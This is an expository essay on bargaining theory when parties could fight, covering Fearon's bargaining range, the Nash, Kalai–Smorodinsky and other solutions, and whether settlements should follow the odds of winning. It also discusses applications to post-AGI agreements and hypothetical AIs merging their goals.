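# Why a fair bargain need not follow the odds of winning a fight

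## What are two parties bargaining over when they could fight instead?

A bargaining problem is a situation in which two parties can both gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. Examples include a union and an employer before a strike, litigants before a trial, and two states that claim the same province. In each case, either party can reject every offer and fight. Fighting is a gamble that wastes resources whoever wins, so both parties usually have reason to settle, and the hard part is agreeing on terms. One common proposal, the proportional split, gives each party a share equal to its chance of winning. Under this rule, a state with an 80 percent chance of winning a war over a province would get 80 percent of the province without the war. Judging this or any other proposal requires knowing what each party could expect from fighting and how much the two would save together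 by not fighting.

### The bargaining range

Two parties, A and B, contest a resource of size 1. An agreement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole resource with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, in the same units as the resource. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this model to ask why states go to war when both sides know beforehand that war is costly.

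Suppose for now that each party values a share at exactly its size. Their expected payoffs from fighting are then:

- for A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A
- for B: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − c_B = 1 − p − c_B

A does better by settling whenever x is above p − c_A. B does better by settling whenever 1 − x is above 1 − p − c_B, which is the same as x being below p + c_B. So both parties prefer any x between p − c_A and p + c_B to a fight. This interval, the bargaining range, is c_A + c_B wide unless it is cut off at 0 or 1.

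If A is clearly the stronger party, with p = 0.8, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, then A expects 0.7 from fighting and B expects 0.1. Any agreement that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 is therefore better for both than a fight. Fearon gives an example with even odds, in which two people can either divide $100 or each pay $20 for a 50 percent chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so any division that gives each person more than $30 is better for both.

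The costs are measured relative to the stakes. Fearon points out that c_A is large if the war would devastate A, and also if A would suffer little but has little to gain from winning.

The range is never empty because it always contains the division x = p. There, A gets p, which is more than p − c_A, and B gets 1 − p, which is more than 1 − p − c_B. This holds for any odds and any positive costs. Fearon's proof extends it to parties who dislike risk. Such a party values a guaranteed share p at least as highly as a gamble that yields everything with probability p, so the same division still works and the range, if anything, gets wider. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, gets the same effect from diminishing returns. If the prize is farmland, the winner of a war ends up with more land than it can use well and the loser with too little.

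The result assumes, among other things, that the parties know the odds. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 while B thinks the odds are even, A will not take less than 0.7 and B will not concede more than 0.6. In general, the range disappears when A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than c_A + c_B. But if a fight destroys more than half the prize, some division beats fighting for both parties even when each is certain of victory. This follows from the formula in Sanchez-Pages's *Bargaining and Conflict with Incomplete Information*, which measures damage by the fraction of the prize that survives a fight.

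Another assumption is that neither party likes to gamble. Maresca (2025), in *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining*, replaces Fearon's rational parties with ones who take risks to avoid losses and who misweigh probabilities, as people often do in experiments. If each side also believes the entire resource is rightfully its own, so that every concession feels like a loss, mild biases are enough to leave no division that both sides would accept. With costs of 0.1 on each side, Maresca finds no acceptable division when A's chance of winning is between roughly one third and two thirds.

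Finally, the resource has to be divisible. Fearon's example of an indivisible prize is the Spanish throne, which was the subject of the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War. He doubts that many disputes are like this, since parties can usually add money, link other issues or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that supposed indivisibility is really a commitment problem, in which the parties cannot trust each other to keep to a deal.

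Fearon's result is about which agreements exist. Parties can still miss them, because they hide what they know or cannot bind themselves.

### The surplus and the Pareto frontier

The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the parties expect if they reach no agreement. In the example it is (0.7, 0.1), with A's payoff first. These payoffs add up to 0.8, while the parties divide the full 1 if they agree. The difference of 0.2 is the surplus, which equals c_A + c_B, the costs the parties avoid by settling.

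So although the parties talk about the whole province, they are bargaining over only a fifth of it. A can secure 0.7 in expectation without B's consent, and B can secure 0.1 without A's, which leaves 0.2.

An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier if neither party can gain without the other losing. Here the frontier consists of all the divisions that leave nothing unused, and because each party values a share at its size, it is a straight line on which the two payoffs sum to 1. The bargaining range is the stretch of that line on which both do better than at the disagreement point. (Arms complicate the picture. Skaperdas notes that what the parties have already spent on them is gone even if they settle, so the frontier they bargain along lies inside the one they could have had.)

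The idea of a disagreement point goes back to Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which considered two people who might trade and assumed that neither could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. A buyer and seller who fail to agree just walk away. Parties who can fight violate that assumption, and using their expected war payoffs as the disagreement point, in place of Nash's "no trade", is a modelling choice. Sanchez-Pages objects that this choice treats war as the end of bargaining, when about 65 percent of wars between states end in a negotiated settlement. The simplification is tolerable for an all-out fight, which is the case that matters for the proportional split, but less so for a skirmish.

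### Four ways to choose a point in the range

Nothing so far favours 0.71 over 0.89. Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing, called bargaining solutions. In these rules, u_A and u_B are the parties' payoffs from an agreement, and d_A and d_B are their payoffs at the disagreement point. The best payoff A could hope for is m_A, which A gets if B accepts the smallest share that B prefers to fighting, and m_B is the same for B. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) defines these "ideal" payoffs this way for parties who could fight.

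- The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, (u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B).
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain: (u_A − d_A) / (m_A − d_A) = (u_B − d_B) / (m_B − d_B).
- The split-the-surplus solution, also called egalitarian, gives them equal gains: u_A − d_A = u_B − d_B.
- The equal-sacrifice solution leaves them equally far short of their best payoffs: m_A − u_A = m_B − u_B.

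All the last three also require that the agreement lie on the Pareto frontier.

In the example, m_A is 0.9 and m_B is 0.3, and all four solutions give 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B. A's share matches its chance of winning because the two parties' costs of fighting are equal. The solutions always agree when the frontier is a straight line with equal slopes and neither end of the range runs into 0 or 1, but they differ when the frontier bends.

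Suppose that B has diminishing returns, so that a share y is worth √y to B and a quarter of the resource is worth half as much as the whole. B's payoff from fighting is still 0.1, but B would now settle for as little as 1 percent of the resource, since √0.01 = 0.1. The bargaining range for A's share therefore runs from 0.70 to 0.99. The table gives A's share under each solution, before and after doubling all of B's utility numbers, which is purely a change of notation.

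| Solution | Straight frontier | B has diminishing returns | Same, B's utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Nash | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Equal-sacrifice | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The last column matters because utility in Nash's sense, which represents how a person ranks gambles, has no natural unit, just as temperature has none. Doubling B's numbers leaves B's preferences unchanged but shifts the split-the-surplus and equal-sacrifice divisions, because these solutions set an amount of A's utility equal to an amount of B's. As Rachmilevitch (2012) explains in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, they make sense only if one can compare the two, for example by measuring both in willingness to pay. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions need no such comparison.

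Nash did not start from the product formula. He started from conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable agreement should meet, and showed that only one solution meets them all:

- Pareto optimality: no other available agreement is better for both parties.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: a change in the units of one party's utility does not change the agreement.
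- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options that the parties would not have chosen become unavailable, they still choose the same agreement.

The proof starts by setting the disagreement point at zero and choosing units so that the point with the largest product of gains becomes (1, 1). No available point can have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because otherwise some available lottery between that point and (1, 1) would have a larger product. The available set therefore fits inside a bigger, symmetric set whose edge is the line where payoffs sum to 2. In that bigger set, (1, 1) is the only choice that satisfies symmetry and Pareto optimality. By the last axiom, removing the extra options doesn't change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the solution to the original problem.

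Critics have attacked the independence axiom most. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with a monotonicity condition: if new options raise the most that one party can get at every payoff level of the other, that party must not end up with less. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, scaled every problem so that each party's best payoff is 1, then looked for the problem on which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ most. In that problem, the Nash solution gives the first party one half and the second its full 1, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party 2/3.

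The other two solutions keep symmetry and, in ordinary two-party problems, Pareto optimality, but give up scale invariance. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai 1977) is the source of the split-the-surplus solution, which in return has a stronger kind of monotonicity, in that enlarging the options never hurts either party if the disagreement point stays fixed. The equal-sacrifice solution comes from work on dividing a bankrupt estate among creditors. It depends on the disagreement point only through the best payoffs m_A and m_B, so the fighting payoffs tend to matter less under it than under the others. Rachmilevitch reports that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-invariant solution that always gives each party at least the smaller of the payoffs it would get under the split-the-surplus and equal-sacrifice solutions.

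### What "power" can mean

Someone who calls A the more powerful party may mean that A would probably win, could better endure a fight, or could do B more harm. If p rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the whole range moves up, from 0.7–0.9 to 0.8–1.0. If A instead becomes better at enduring a fight, so that c_A halves to 0.05, only the lower end moves, to 0.75. If A instead finds a way to hurt B more, so that c_B doubles to 0.2, only the upper end moves, to 1.0.

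One side's chance of winning rises only when the other's falls, but two sides can both ruin each other, and the pain one suffers does not relieve the other's. Schelling bases his account of coercion on this difference in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. His example is Cyprus, where Greeks and Turks could hurt each other indefinitely but neither could quite seize what it wanted. In the running example, suppose that B would still lose four times out of five but could inflict damage worth 0.5 on A. A's payoff from fighting would fall to 0.3, and an equal split of the surplus would give A 0.6 instead of 0.8.

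A single number such as c_B combines A's capacity to hurt with B's capacity to endure. Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, separates them in a model where the parties exchange offers and can fight a round after each refusal. A party's capacity to endure pain determines how much it may have to give up, and its capacity to inflict pain determines how much it can demand. The two capacities are not symmetric, because inflicting pain can also hurt the party that does it. For example, the Johnson administration did not attack North Vietnam's irrigation works because it feared drawing China into the war.

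Slantchev's comparison of France in two world wars fits this argument, though it is only an illustration and much else had changed in between. In 1916 the French held Verdun at a cost of about 400,000 casualties. In 1940 they gave up Paris after about 90,000 dead and 250,000 wounded, when the German advance had wrecked their ability to inflict serious losses in return. They still had a little of that ability, since the government could have fled to Algiers and fought on from there, and it secured a German promise not to take over the French fleet for use in the war.

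## Why would anyone divide in proportion to the chance of winning?

Under the proportional split, the terms depend only on the odds of winning, not on which party could better endure a fight or do more damage in one. Several writers on conflict have arrived at this rule or one close to it, and it has advantages, though ignoring those differences can make it look crude.

### The case for following the odds

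*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that when groups with different values compete for control of the future, the terms of a compromise should depend on each group's chance of winning if they kept fighting for everything. By the same reasoning, two evenly matched bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows could take 50 each and avoid the injuries.

A side's chance of winning depends on its future strength as well as its present strength. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce the suffering of wild animals is small but could grow a lot, so he would not have it settle early for minor concessions. He compares the movement to a startup whose founders can sell now or hold out for more, at the risk of getting less. Groupon, for example, turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. Tomasik thinks compromises are "necessarily weighted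 by power", even though people's sense of fairness may call for giving everyone an equal say, because a party that expects to get more by fighting has no reason to sign.

The essayist Scott Alexander describes a more radical version in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). One superintelligent AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. A war would waste resources on arms, could leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, and might drive the loser to wreck everything. If both AIs agree that the paperclip-maker has a 60 percent chance of winning, they could instead rewrite themselves as a single successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This is known as a values handshake. The successor can use each resource for whichever product it suits best, whereas two AIs separated by a border would have to trade to do the same.

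Another argument rests on what the parties don't know. A party that could get better terms by seeming willing to fight has a reason to understate what a war would cost it. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, studied bargaining in which everyone knows p, each side's costs are private, and either side can reject a deal. They proved that some bargaining procedures always avoid war, and that the terms under any such procedure cannot depend on the parties' private costs.

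The proportional split meets this condition because both parties accept it whatever their costs. It is the only fixed division that does if the costs could be as low as zero. With p = 0.8, A would refuse anything much below 0.8 if it could fight at almost no cost, and B would refuse to concede much more than 0.8 if it could do the same. A mediator who knows the odds but not the costs therefore has a good reason to propose 0.8.

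All this assumes that the parties know the odds. Fey and Ramsay show that if the parties have private information about their strength, and war would do little enough damage, every procedure with voluntary agreements carries some risk of war unless an outsider subsidises the peace.

### A sure share against a gamble

Risk aversion and diminishing returns both make a guaranteed share p better than a fight, even if the fight would destroy nothing. To see why, let u(x) be the value that A puts on a share x, and suppose that each additional bit of the resource is worth less to A than the last, so that the graph of u bends downwards. Then for any p strictly between 0 and 1:

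u(p) > p × u(1) + (1 − p) × u(0)

The left side of the inequality is the value of a guaranteed share p. The right side is the expected value of a fight that A wins with probability p. The right side is also the height, at p, of the straight line joining the two ends of the graph, and a graph that bends downwards lies above that line. The same inequality holds for B with 1 − p in place of p, so both parties prefer the proportional split to the fight.

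Skaperdas accounts for diminishing returns by letting u stand for what a party can produce, such as the harvest from a given amount of land. The argument therefore works even for parties who don't mind risk.

The gains can be large. Suppose a share x is worth √x to either party and A's chance of winning is p = 0.8. A's payoff rises from 0.8 in a fight to √0.8, or about 0.89, under the proportional split. B's payoff more than doubles, from 0.2 to √0.2, or about 0.45.

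The inequality reverses for parties with increasing returns. Tomasik imagines an agent who believes the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. This agent would rather have an even chance of all the matter in the universe, worth 1/2, than a guaranteed half of it, worth 1/4. If two such agents faced odds of 80–20 and fighting wasted nothing, the stronger would demand at least 89 percent of the resource and the weaker at least 45 percent, so no division would satisfy both. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. If fighting wastes resources, even they could do better by drawing lots at the same odds than by fighting.

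### Agreeing before the odds shift

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the argument from risk aversion to the United States and China. (Forethought researches how to prepare for very advanced AI, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In its example, one power will eventually gain a large enough lead to take nearly all future resources, unless they agree to share. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both powers value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000.

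At even odds, each power values the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units, since log₁₀(100) = 2 is halfway between log₁₀(1) = 0 and log₁₀(10,000) = 4. An agreement could give each of them 5,000. Only 200 units in total would leave both as well off as racing, so the surplus, measured in resources, is 9,800 units, or 98 percent of the total.

The surplus shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict. It is about 60 percent of the total when one power has a 90 percent chance of winning, and about 9 percent when that chance is 99 percent. So if the odds are even today but news next year will move them to 90–10 in one direction or the other, the parties will lose more than a third of the surplus by waiting for the news. Forethought shows that, if both powers share the same information and update on it rationally, the expected surplus can only fall over time, whatever the odds are now.

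A proportional split gives risk-averse parties a reason to agree early. For rational parties, today's estimate of the chance of winning is the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow. Waiting to divide by tomorrow's odds therefore gives a party the same expected share, but with more risk. If the parties plan to divide the surplus evenly instead, Forethought finds that the stronger side has a reason to hold out, and the weaker side may have to compensate it for settling early.

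Timing creates a difficulty for the values handshake, because Alexander suggests that superintelligences might both know who would win before any fighting. If they knew this for certain, p, one side's chance of winning, would be 1 or 0, and the proportional split would give the loser nothing. Yet the winner would still give something up to avoid a destructive war.

Any early agreement also has to hold once one side becomes confident that it could break the deal and take everything. At that point, sanctions and a damaged reputation would not deter it. Forethought discusses ways to address this, such as having the two powers grow in step so that neither can break away, or having them jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the treaty. It is unsure whether such a deal could be enforced, but more hopeful than not.

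### Acceptable, but not uniquely so

Most of these arguments compare the proportional split with a fight and show that both parties should prefer the split. But as Skaperdas points out after each of his proofs, both should also prefer many other divisions to a fight.

In the earlier square-root example, with p = 0.8 and no destruction, A accepts any share of at least 0.64, because √0.64 = 0.8, and B accepts any share of at least 0.04, because √0.04 = 0.2. The bargaining range for A's share therefore runs from 0.64 to 0.96. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, gives A about 0.82. At the proportional split of 0.80, moving a hundredth of the resource from B to A would raise A's gain by about 6 percent and lower B's by less than 5 percent, so the product would go up. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives A about 0.82, the split-the-surplus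 solution gives A 0.88, and the equal-sacrifice solution gives A 0.76, so none of the four matches the proportional split.

In Forethought's example the range is much wider. At even odds, either power would accept as little as 1 percent of the resources. Both would accept an equal division unless one had more than a 92 percent chance of winning, so a power with a 90 percent chance would still rather take half than race for everything.

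This is hard to square with Tomasik's claim that compromises are necessarily weighted by power, if he means that shares must follow the odds. A party's strength determines the least it will accept, which is about 40 percent for the nine-in-ten favourite, but the odds alone do not determine how the parties divide the rest. Tomasik cites Fearon for the view that a settlement should fall roughly at the odds, but Fearon proved only that the bargaining range contains that point. Tomasik's own appendix uses the odds only as a floor under each side's payoff. In one example, the odds are 80–20 and the two sides' aims partly overlap. The Nash solution gives the stronger side about 88 percent of what total victory would be worth to it, and the weaker side about 34 percent.

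The range shrinks to the single point p in one case, when both parties value resources linearly and fighting costs nothing, but then they have nothing to gain from agreeing. As Tomasik notes, an AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples would be indifferent between a guaranteed division of two thirds to one third and a contest at those odds.

The argument from private costs gives a stronger reason to choose p in particular, but it also depends on how little the parties know about each other's costs. If everyone knows that a war would cost each side at least 0.1, then at p = 0.8 any fixed division between 0.7 and 0.9, not just 0.8, is sure to be acceptable to both.

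Skaperdas shows that the proportional split can also be inefficient when the parties own other goods that they use together with the contested one. Suppose A and B divide a territory 80–20, each has one unit of labour, and each party's harvest is the square root of the product of its land and labour. A harvests 0.89 and B 0.45. If A then trades land for some of B's labour, leaving A with 66% of the land and 1.32 units of labour, both harvests rise, to about 0.93 for A and 0.48 for B.

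### Weights are not shares

The values handshake raises the question of what it means to merge two sets of goals 60–40. Alexander describes a mix of products, with 60 percent paperclips and 40 percent thumbtacks. An older proposal, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), applies the proportions to the AIs' utility functions instead. It compares two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that merge avoid the costs of haggling and enforcing contracts, but then have to keep managers and employees working towards the common goal. AIs could avoid that problem too by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, checking its design once, and handing over everything they own.

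A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports this design. As stated in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), the theorem is that if the parties agree on how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights, and setting them equal to the odds of winning, such as 0.6 and 0.4, does not generally produce shares of 60 and 40 percent.

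Let the merged AI choose A's share x to maximise 0.6 × u_A + 0.4 × u_B.

- If both parties value resources linearly, the sum is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x. It increases all the way to x = 1, so A gets everything.
- If both values are logarithmic, the sum is 0.6 log x + 0.4 log(1 − x). It is largest where 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.6, so the division is 60–40.

With square-root values, the same weights give A about 69 percent. In the linear case, B would refuse to merge because it would get nothing from the merger, but would expect 40 percent of the resource from a costless fight.

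The table shows A's share when the odds are 80–20. The last column uses 0.8 and 0.2 as weights. The logarithmic row follows Forethought's example, in which the loser of a fight keeps one ten-thousandth of the total.

| How both parties value resources | Bargaining range | Nash solution | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly, and fighting is free | 0.80 only | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| By the square root | 0.64 to 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
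| Logarithmically | 0.16 to more than 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The Nash solution gives the stronger party slightly more than its chance of winning in the square-root case and slightly less in the logarithmic case. So even when both parties' values have the same shape, that shape can move the bargain to either side of p. The weighted sum matches the odds only with logarithmic values, and the match also depends on the units of utility. If B's utility numbers are doubled, the 0.6 and 0.4 weights give A 43 percent instead of 60.

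Dai soon found a case in which no weighted sum of utilities would be acceptable to both sides. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), one AI wants paperclips and the other staples, and each counts the outcome as a success only if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its product. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge.

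The proportional split fails here too. If each AI's chance of winning is between 40 and 60 percent, dividing the universe by the odds leaves both below the threshold, and both would do better to fight, as long as the winner could still convert 60 percent of the universe. A lottery that commits the successor to one of the two goals could work. Standard decision theory can't account for a successor that insists on such a lottery, because under that theory a coin toss between two outcomes is never preferable to the better of them. Dai took this to suggest that the standard theory suits individuals better than groups. The lottery would also have to be binding, because the AI that lost the draw would gain nothing by keeping its word.

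## How does the split change when a fight would destroy the prize or both sides?

In most of the examples so far, the winner of a fight took the resource intact. But a war over farmland can ruin the farmland, and a long strike can bankrupt the company whose profits the two sides want to divide. The more of the prize a fight would destroy, the less a good chance of winning is worth. If nothing would be left to win, the odds of winning no longer affect the bargain.

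### When a fight destroys part of the prize

Skaperdas represents destruction by a surviving fraction, φ, which is the part of the resource that is left for the winner. If φ is 0.5, the winner gets half of what the two were fighting over. Suppose that both parties are risk-neutral, so that each values a share at exactly its size, and that fighting has no other cost. Their expected payoffs from a fight are:

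- for A: φ × p
- for B: φ × (1 − p)

These add up to φ, whereas the parties can divide the full 1 if they agree. The surplus is therefore 1 − φ. If each party gets its payoff from fighting plus half the surplus, the result is:

A's share = φp + (1 − φ)/2

All four of the bargaining solutions introduced earlier give this share. A would accept no less than φp and could hope for at most 1 − φ(1 − p), so A can gain at most 1 − φ, as can B. Along the frontier, each unit one party gains is a unit the other loses. Requiring equal gains, equal fractions of the largest gain or equal shortfalls from the best payoff therefore leads to the midpoint of the bargaining range. The product of the gains is also largest there, because their sum is fixed. Skaperdas notes that any symmetric solution gives the same share.

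With p = 0.8, the formula gives:

| Surviving fraction φ | A's payoff from fighting | B's payoff from fighting | Bargaining range for A's share | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 only | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.96 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |

The formula equals 1/2 + φ(p − 1/2), so A's lead over an equal division is proportional to φ, the fraction of the prize that a fight would leave.

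The proportional split is still inside the bargaining range. At φ = 0.5, the parties' payoffs from fighting are 0.4 and 0.1, which already reflect the odds. The remaining 0.5 exists only if both agree, and A could not get any of it by winning, yet the proportional split gives A four fifths of it.

Destruction also makes errors about the odds matter less. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and B puts A's chance at 0.7, the shares they calculate for A differ by 0.2 when φ is 1, but by 0.04 when φ is 0.2. Sanchez-Pages measures the room for such disagreements by a "loss ratio", the destroyed part of the prize divided by the surviving part. Both parties can accept some division as long as their estimates of A's chance differ by less than this ratio. The ratio is 0.25 when φ is 0.8 and grows without limit as φ approaches zero.

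### A chance of losing everything

A fight might instead have some chance q of destroying the whole prize and otherwise leave it intact. Let p be A's chance of winning if anyone wins. A then expects (1 − q) × p from fighting, and B expects (1 − q) × (1 − p). These are the same payoffs as before with φ = 1 − q, so for risk-neutral parties an even chance of total destruction has the same effect as the certain loss of half the prize. If the prize would be damaged even when it survived, φ is the chance that it survives times the fraction that remains. For example, an even chance of total destruction and a loss of one fifth otherwise give φ = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and A's share is 0.62.

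The surviving fraction, φ, can depend on the weapons the parties choose. In *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, Chang and Luo model damage that grows with both sides' arms. Suppose a weapon raises A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers φ from 0.5 to 0.3. A's share falls from 0.65 to 0.62, even before A pays for the weapon. Chang and Luo also cite an experiment in which people fought less often when destruction grew with their arms than when it did not.

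### Who bears the loss

When each side paid 0.1 to fight, A still got exactly 0.80, because the two costs were equal. More generally, if the parties pay c_A and c_B whoever wins, adding half the surplus to A's payoff from fighting gives:

A's share = p − c_A + (c_A + c_B)/2 = p + (c_B − c_A)/2

This holds as long as neither end of the bargaining range is cut off at 0 or 1. The two sides' total losses from fighting cancel out, leaving only the difference between their losses. The party that would suffer less gains half of that difference.

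The formula with φ is a special case. When a fight destroys part of the prize, a party loses only what it would otherwise have won. The expected loss is (1 − φ)p for A and (1 − φ)(1 − p) for B, so the favourite expects to lose more, which pulls the division towards one half.

Three fights show how much this matters. In each, p is 0.8 and the expected waste is 0.2.

- The fight destroys a fifth of the prize. A's expected loss is 0.16 and B's is 0.04, so A's share is 0.74.
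- Each side pays 0.1 whoever wins. A's share is 0.80.
- The loser alone pays 0.2, as in another version of Skaperdas's model. A's expected loss is now 0.04 and B's is 0.16, so A's share is 0.86.

A more destructive fight does not always help the weaker party. If the winner would burn the loser's cities or execute its leaders, the stronger party can get a share of the prize even larger than its chance of winning.

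### When the parties have other things to lose

A and B may also own things that are not in dispute. Call the value of these prior holdings h_A and h_B, in the same units as the contested resource, and suppose that mutual destruction would wipe them out too. If the parties agree, A ends up with h_A + x and B with h_B + 1 − x. If a fight is certain to destroy everything, both end up with nothing, so these totals are also their gains from agreeing. Setting them equal gives:

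A's share = 1/2 − (h_A − h_B)/2

If A already owns 0.5 and B owns 0.1, A gets 0.3 of the contested resource and B gets 0.7, so each has 0.8 in total. If A's holdings exceed B's by more than 1, even giving B the whole contested resource would not equalise the gains.

When destruction has probability q, and the loser of a fight without mutual destruction keeps its own holdings, the same steps give:

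A's share = (1 − q)p + q/2 − q(h_A − h_B)/2

Suppose A would win 80 percent of fights that had a winner (p = 0.8), and mutual destruction would mean a loss of h_A = 1 for A and h_B = 0.2 for B. A's share of the prize is 0.80 if there is no chance of mutual destruction, 0.45 if the chance is even, and 0.10 if destruction is certain. The share falls below one half once the chance of mutual destruction, q, exceeds about 43 percent, even though A is more likely than B to win.

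Wealth alone does not determine h, so the richer party does not always get less. A party's holdings, including its people's lives, should be valued by how much of the contested resource it would give up to save them. A poor country may care as much about its survival, relative to a disputed island, as a rich one does. If so, h_A and h_B are equal, and certain destruction leads back to an equal division. The next section covers whether a party with little to lose could profit by threatening ruin.

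### Curved frontiers and unequal bargainers

As before, the four solutions give different shares when diminishing returns make the frontier curve. Anbarci and colleagues observe that the split-the-surplus and equal-sacrifice solutions can be far apart when the two parties are different enough. Suppose a share x is worth √x to either party, p is 0.8, and a fight would destroy half the prize. A then gets 0.79 of the prize under the split-the-surplus solution, 0.70 under the Nash solution, 0.68 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and 0.62 under the equal-sacrifice solution. If the frontier were straight, all four would give A 0.65.

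Partial destruction and a chance of total destruction also have different effects when the parties are risk-averse. The Nash solution gives A 0.70 if a fight is sure to destroy half the prize, but 0.63 if it has an even chance of destroying all of it. A risk-averse party prefers a guaranteed half to an even chance of everything, so the likely winner has a better alternative to agreeing when the fight is sure to destroy only half.

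If a fight would leave nothing, both payoffs from fighting are zero for any p, so the odds of winning don't affect the split. This holds however the parties value their shares, but the split may not be equal. If A values a share at its square root and B values it at its size, the Nash solution gives A only one third. Rasmusen (2020) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where each party chooses how tough to be and toughness raises the risk that the talks break down. In that model, parties who are alike split the surplus evenly, and a party that is more averse to risk gets less.

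One party may also be better at bargaining. If A can secure a fraction β of the surplus, its share becomes φp + β(1 − φ). When β equals p, this share is p, the proportional split. Predicting a proportional split of a resource that a fight would ruin therefore means assuming that A's bargaining skill matches its chance of winning. The two might not match, because a country with a small army can have patient diplomats.

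### If neither side would choose to fight

So far we have assumed that a fight follows when talks fail. In practice, one side has to start the fight, and a side that expects to do badly may prefer to keep talking.

In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, Powell (1996) studied a game in which two parties take turns making offers. A party that receives an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer, or pay a cost to try to impose a settlement by force. Powell calls a party dissatisfied if it would do better by using force than by bargaining if force were unavailable. Because force is costly, at most one party can be dissatisfied. If neither is, the option of using force does not affect the terms. If one is, the other offers it roughly what it could expect from fighting and keeps the surplus. The dissatisfied party gains nothing by holding out for half of the surplus, because further bargaining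 would not bring a better offer and fighting would bring no more than it has been offered.

If the parties are risk-neutral, equally patient and cannot use the resource until they agree, bargaining without force would end in roughly equal shares. Under Powell's logic, with the costs of fighting known, the favourite then gets the larger of one half and φp. With p = 0.8, the favourite gets 0.64 at φ = 0.8, rather than the 0.74 in the table, and 0.50 at φ = 0.5, rather than 0.65. At this value of p, the odds no longer affect the split once a fight would destroy more than three eighths of the prize. If the parties already divide the resource between them, the favourite's existing share replaces one half in the comparison with φp.

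Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the same principle in an experiment where bargainers could take an outside option instead of agreeing. They predicted that the option would not affect the deal unless a bargainer would really take it, and this prediction did well against the conventional one.

The answer changes if a fight can break out without anyone choosing it. Let φ be 0.5 and p be 0.8, so that fighting is worth 0.4 to A and 0.1 to B, and suppose that each refused offer carries a 10 percent risk of a fight. Let X be the share A demands when it makes an offer, and Y the share B offers A when it is B's turn. Each party offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting and refusing:

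- B is indifferent if 1 − X = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − Y).
- A is indifferent if Y = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × X.

The solution is X = 0.66 and Y = 0.64, to two decimals. As the risk per refusal shrinks, both approach 0.65, the share the formula gives. A small risk is enough because a party must take it again each time it postpones agreement. Whether the formula or Powell's result applies to a ruinous fight therefore depends largely on whether the parties could end up in one against their will.

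### Nuclear deterrence and threats that leave something to chance

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes this problem in Cold War Europe, where the Soviet army was much stronger than the Western alliance's conventional forces. An American defence of Western Europe would almost certainly have required nuclear weapons, and many Europeans and Americans doubted that the United States would risk a nuclear war, which would have ruined it as well, to defend its allies. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that no state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear strike on an opponent able to strike back unless its own existence was at stake. If both sides know this, the threat of mutual ruin seems empty, and conventional strength might decide the terms after all.

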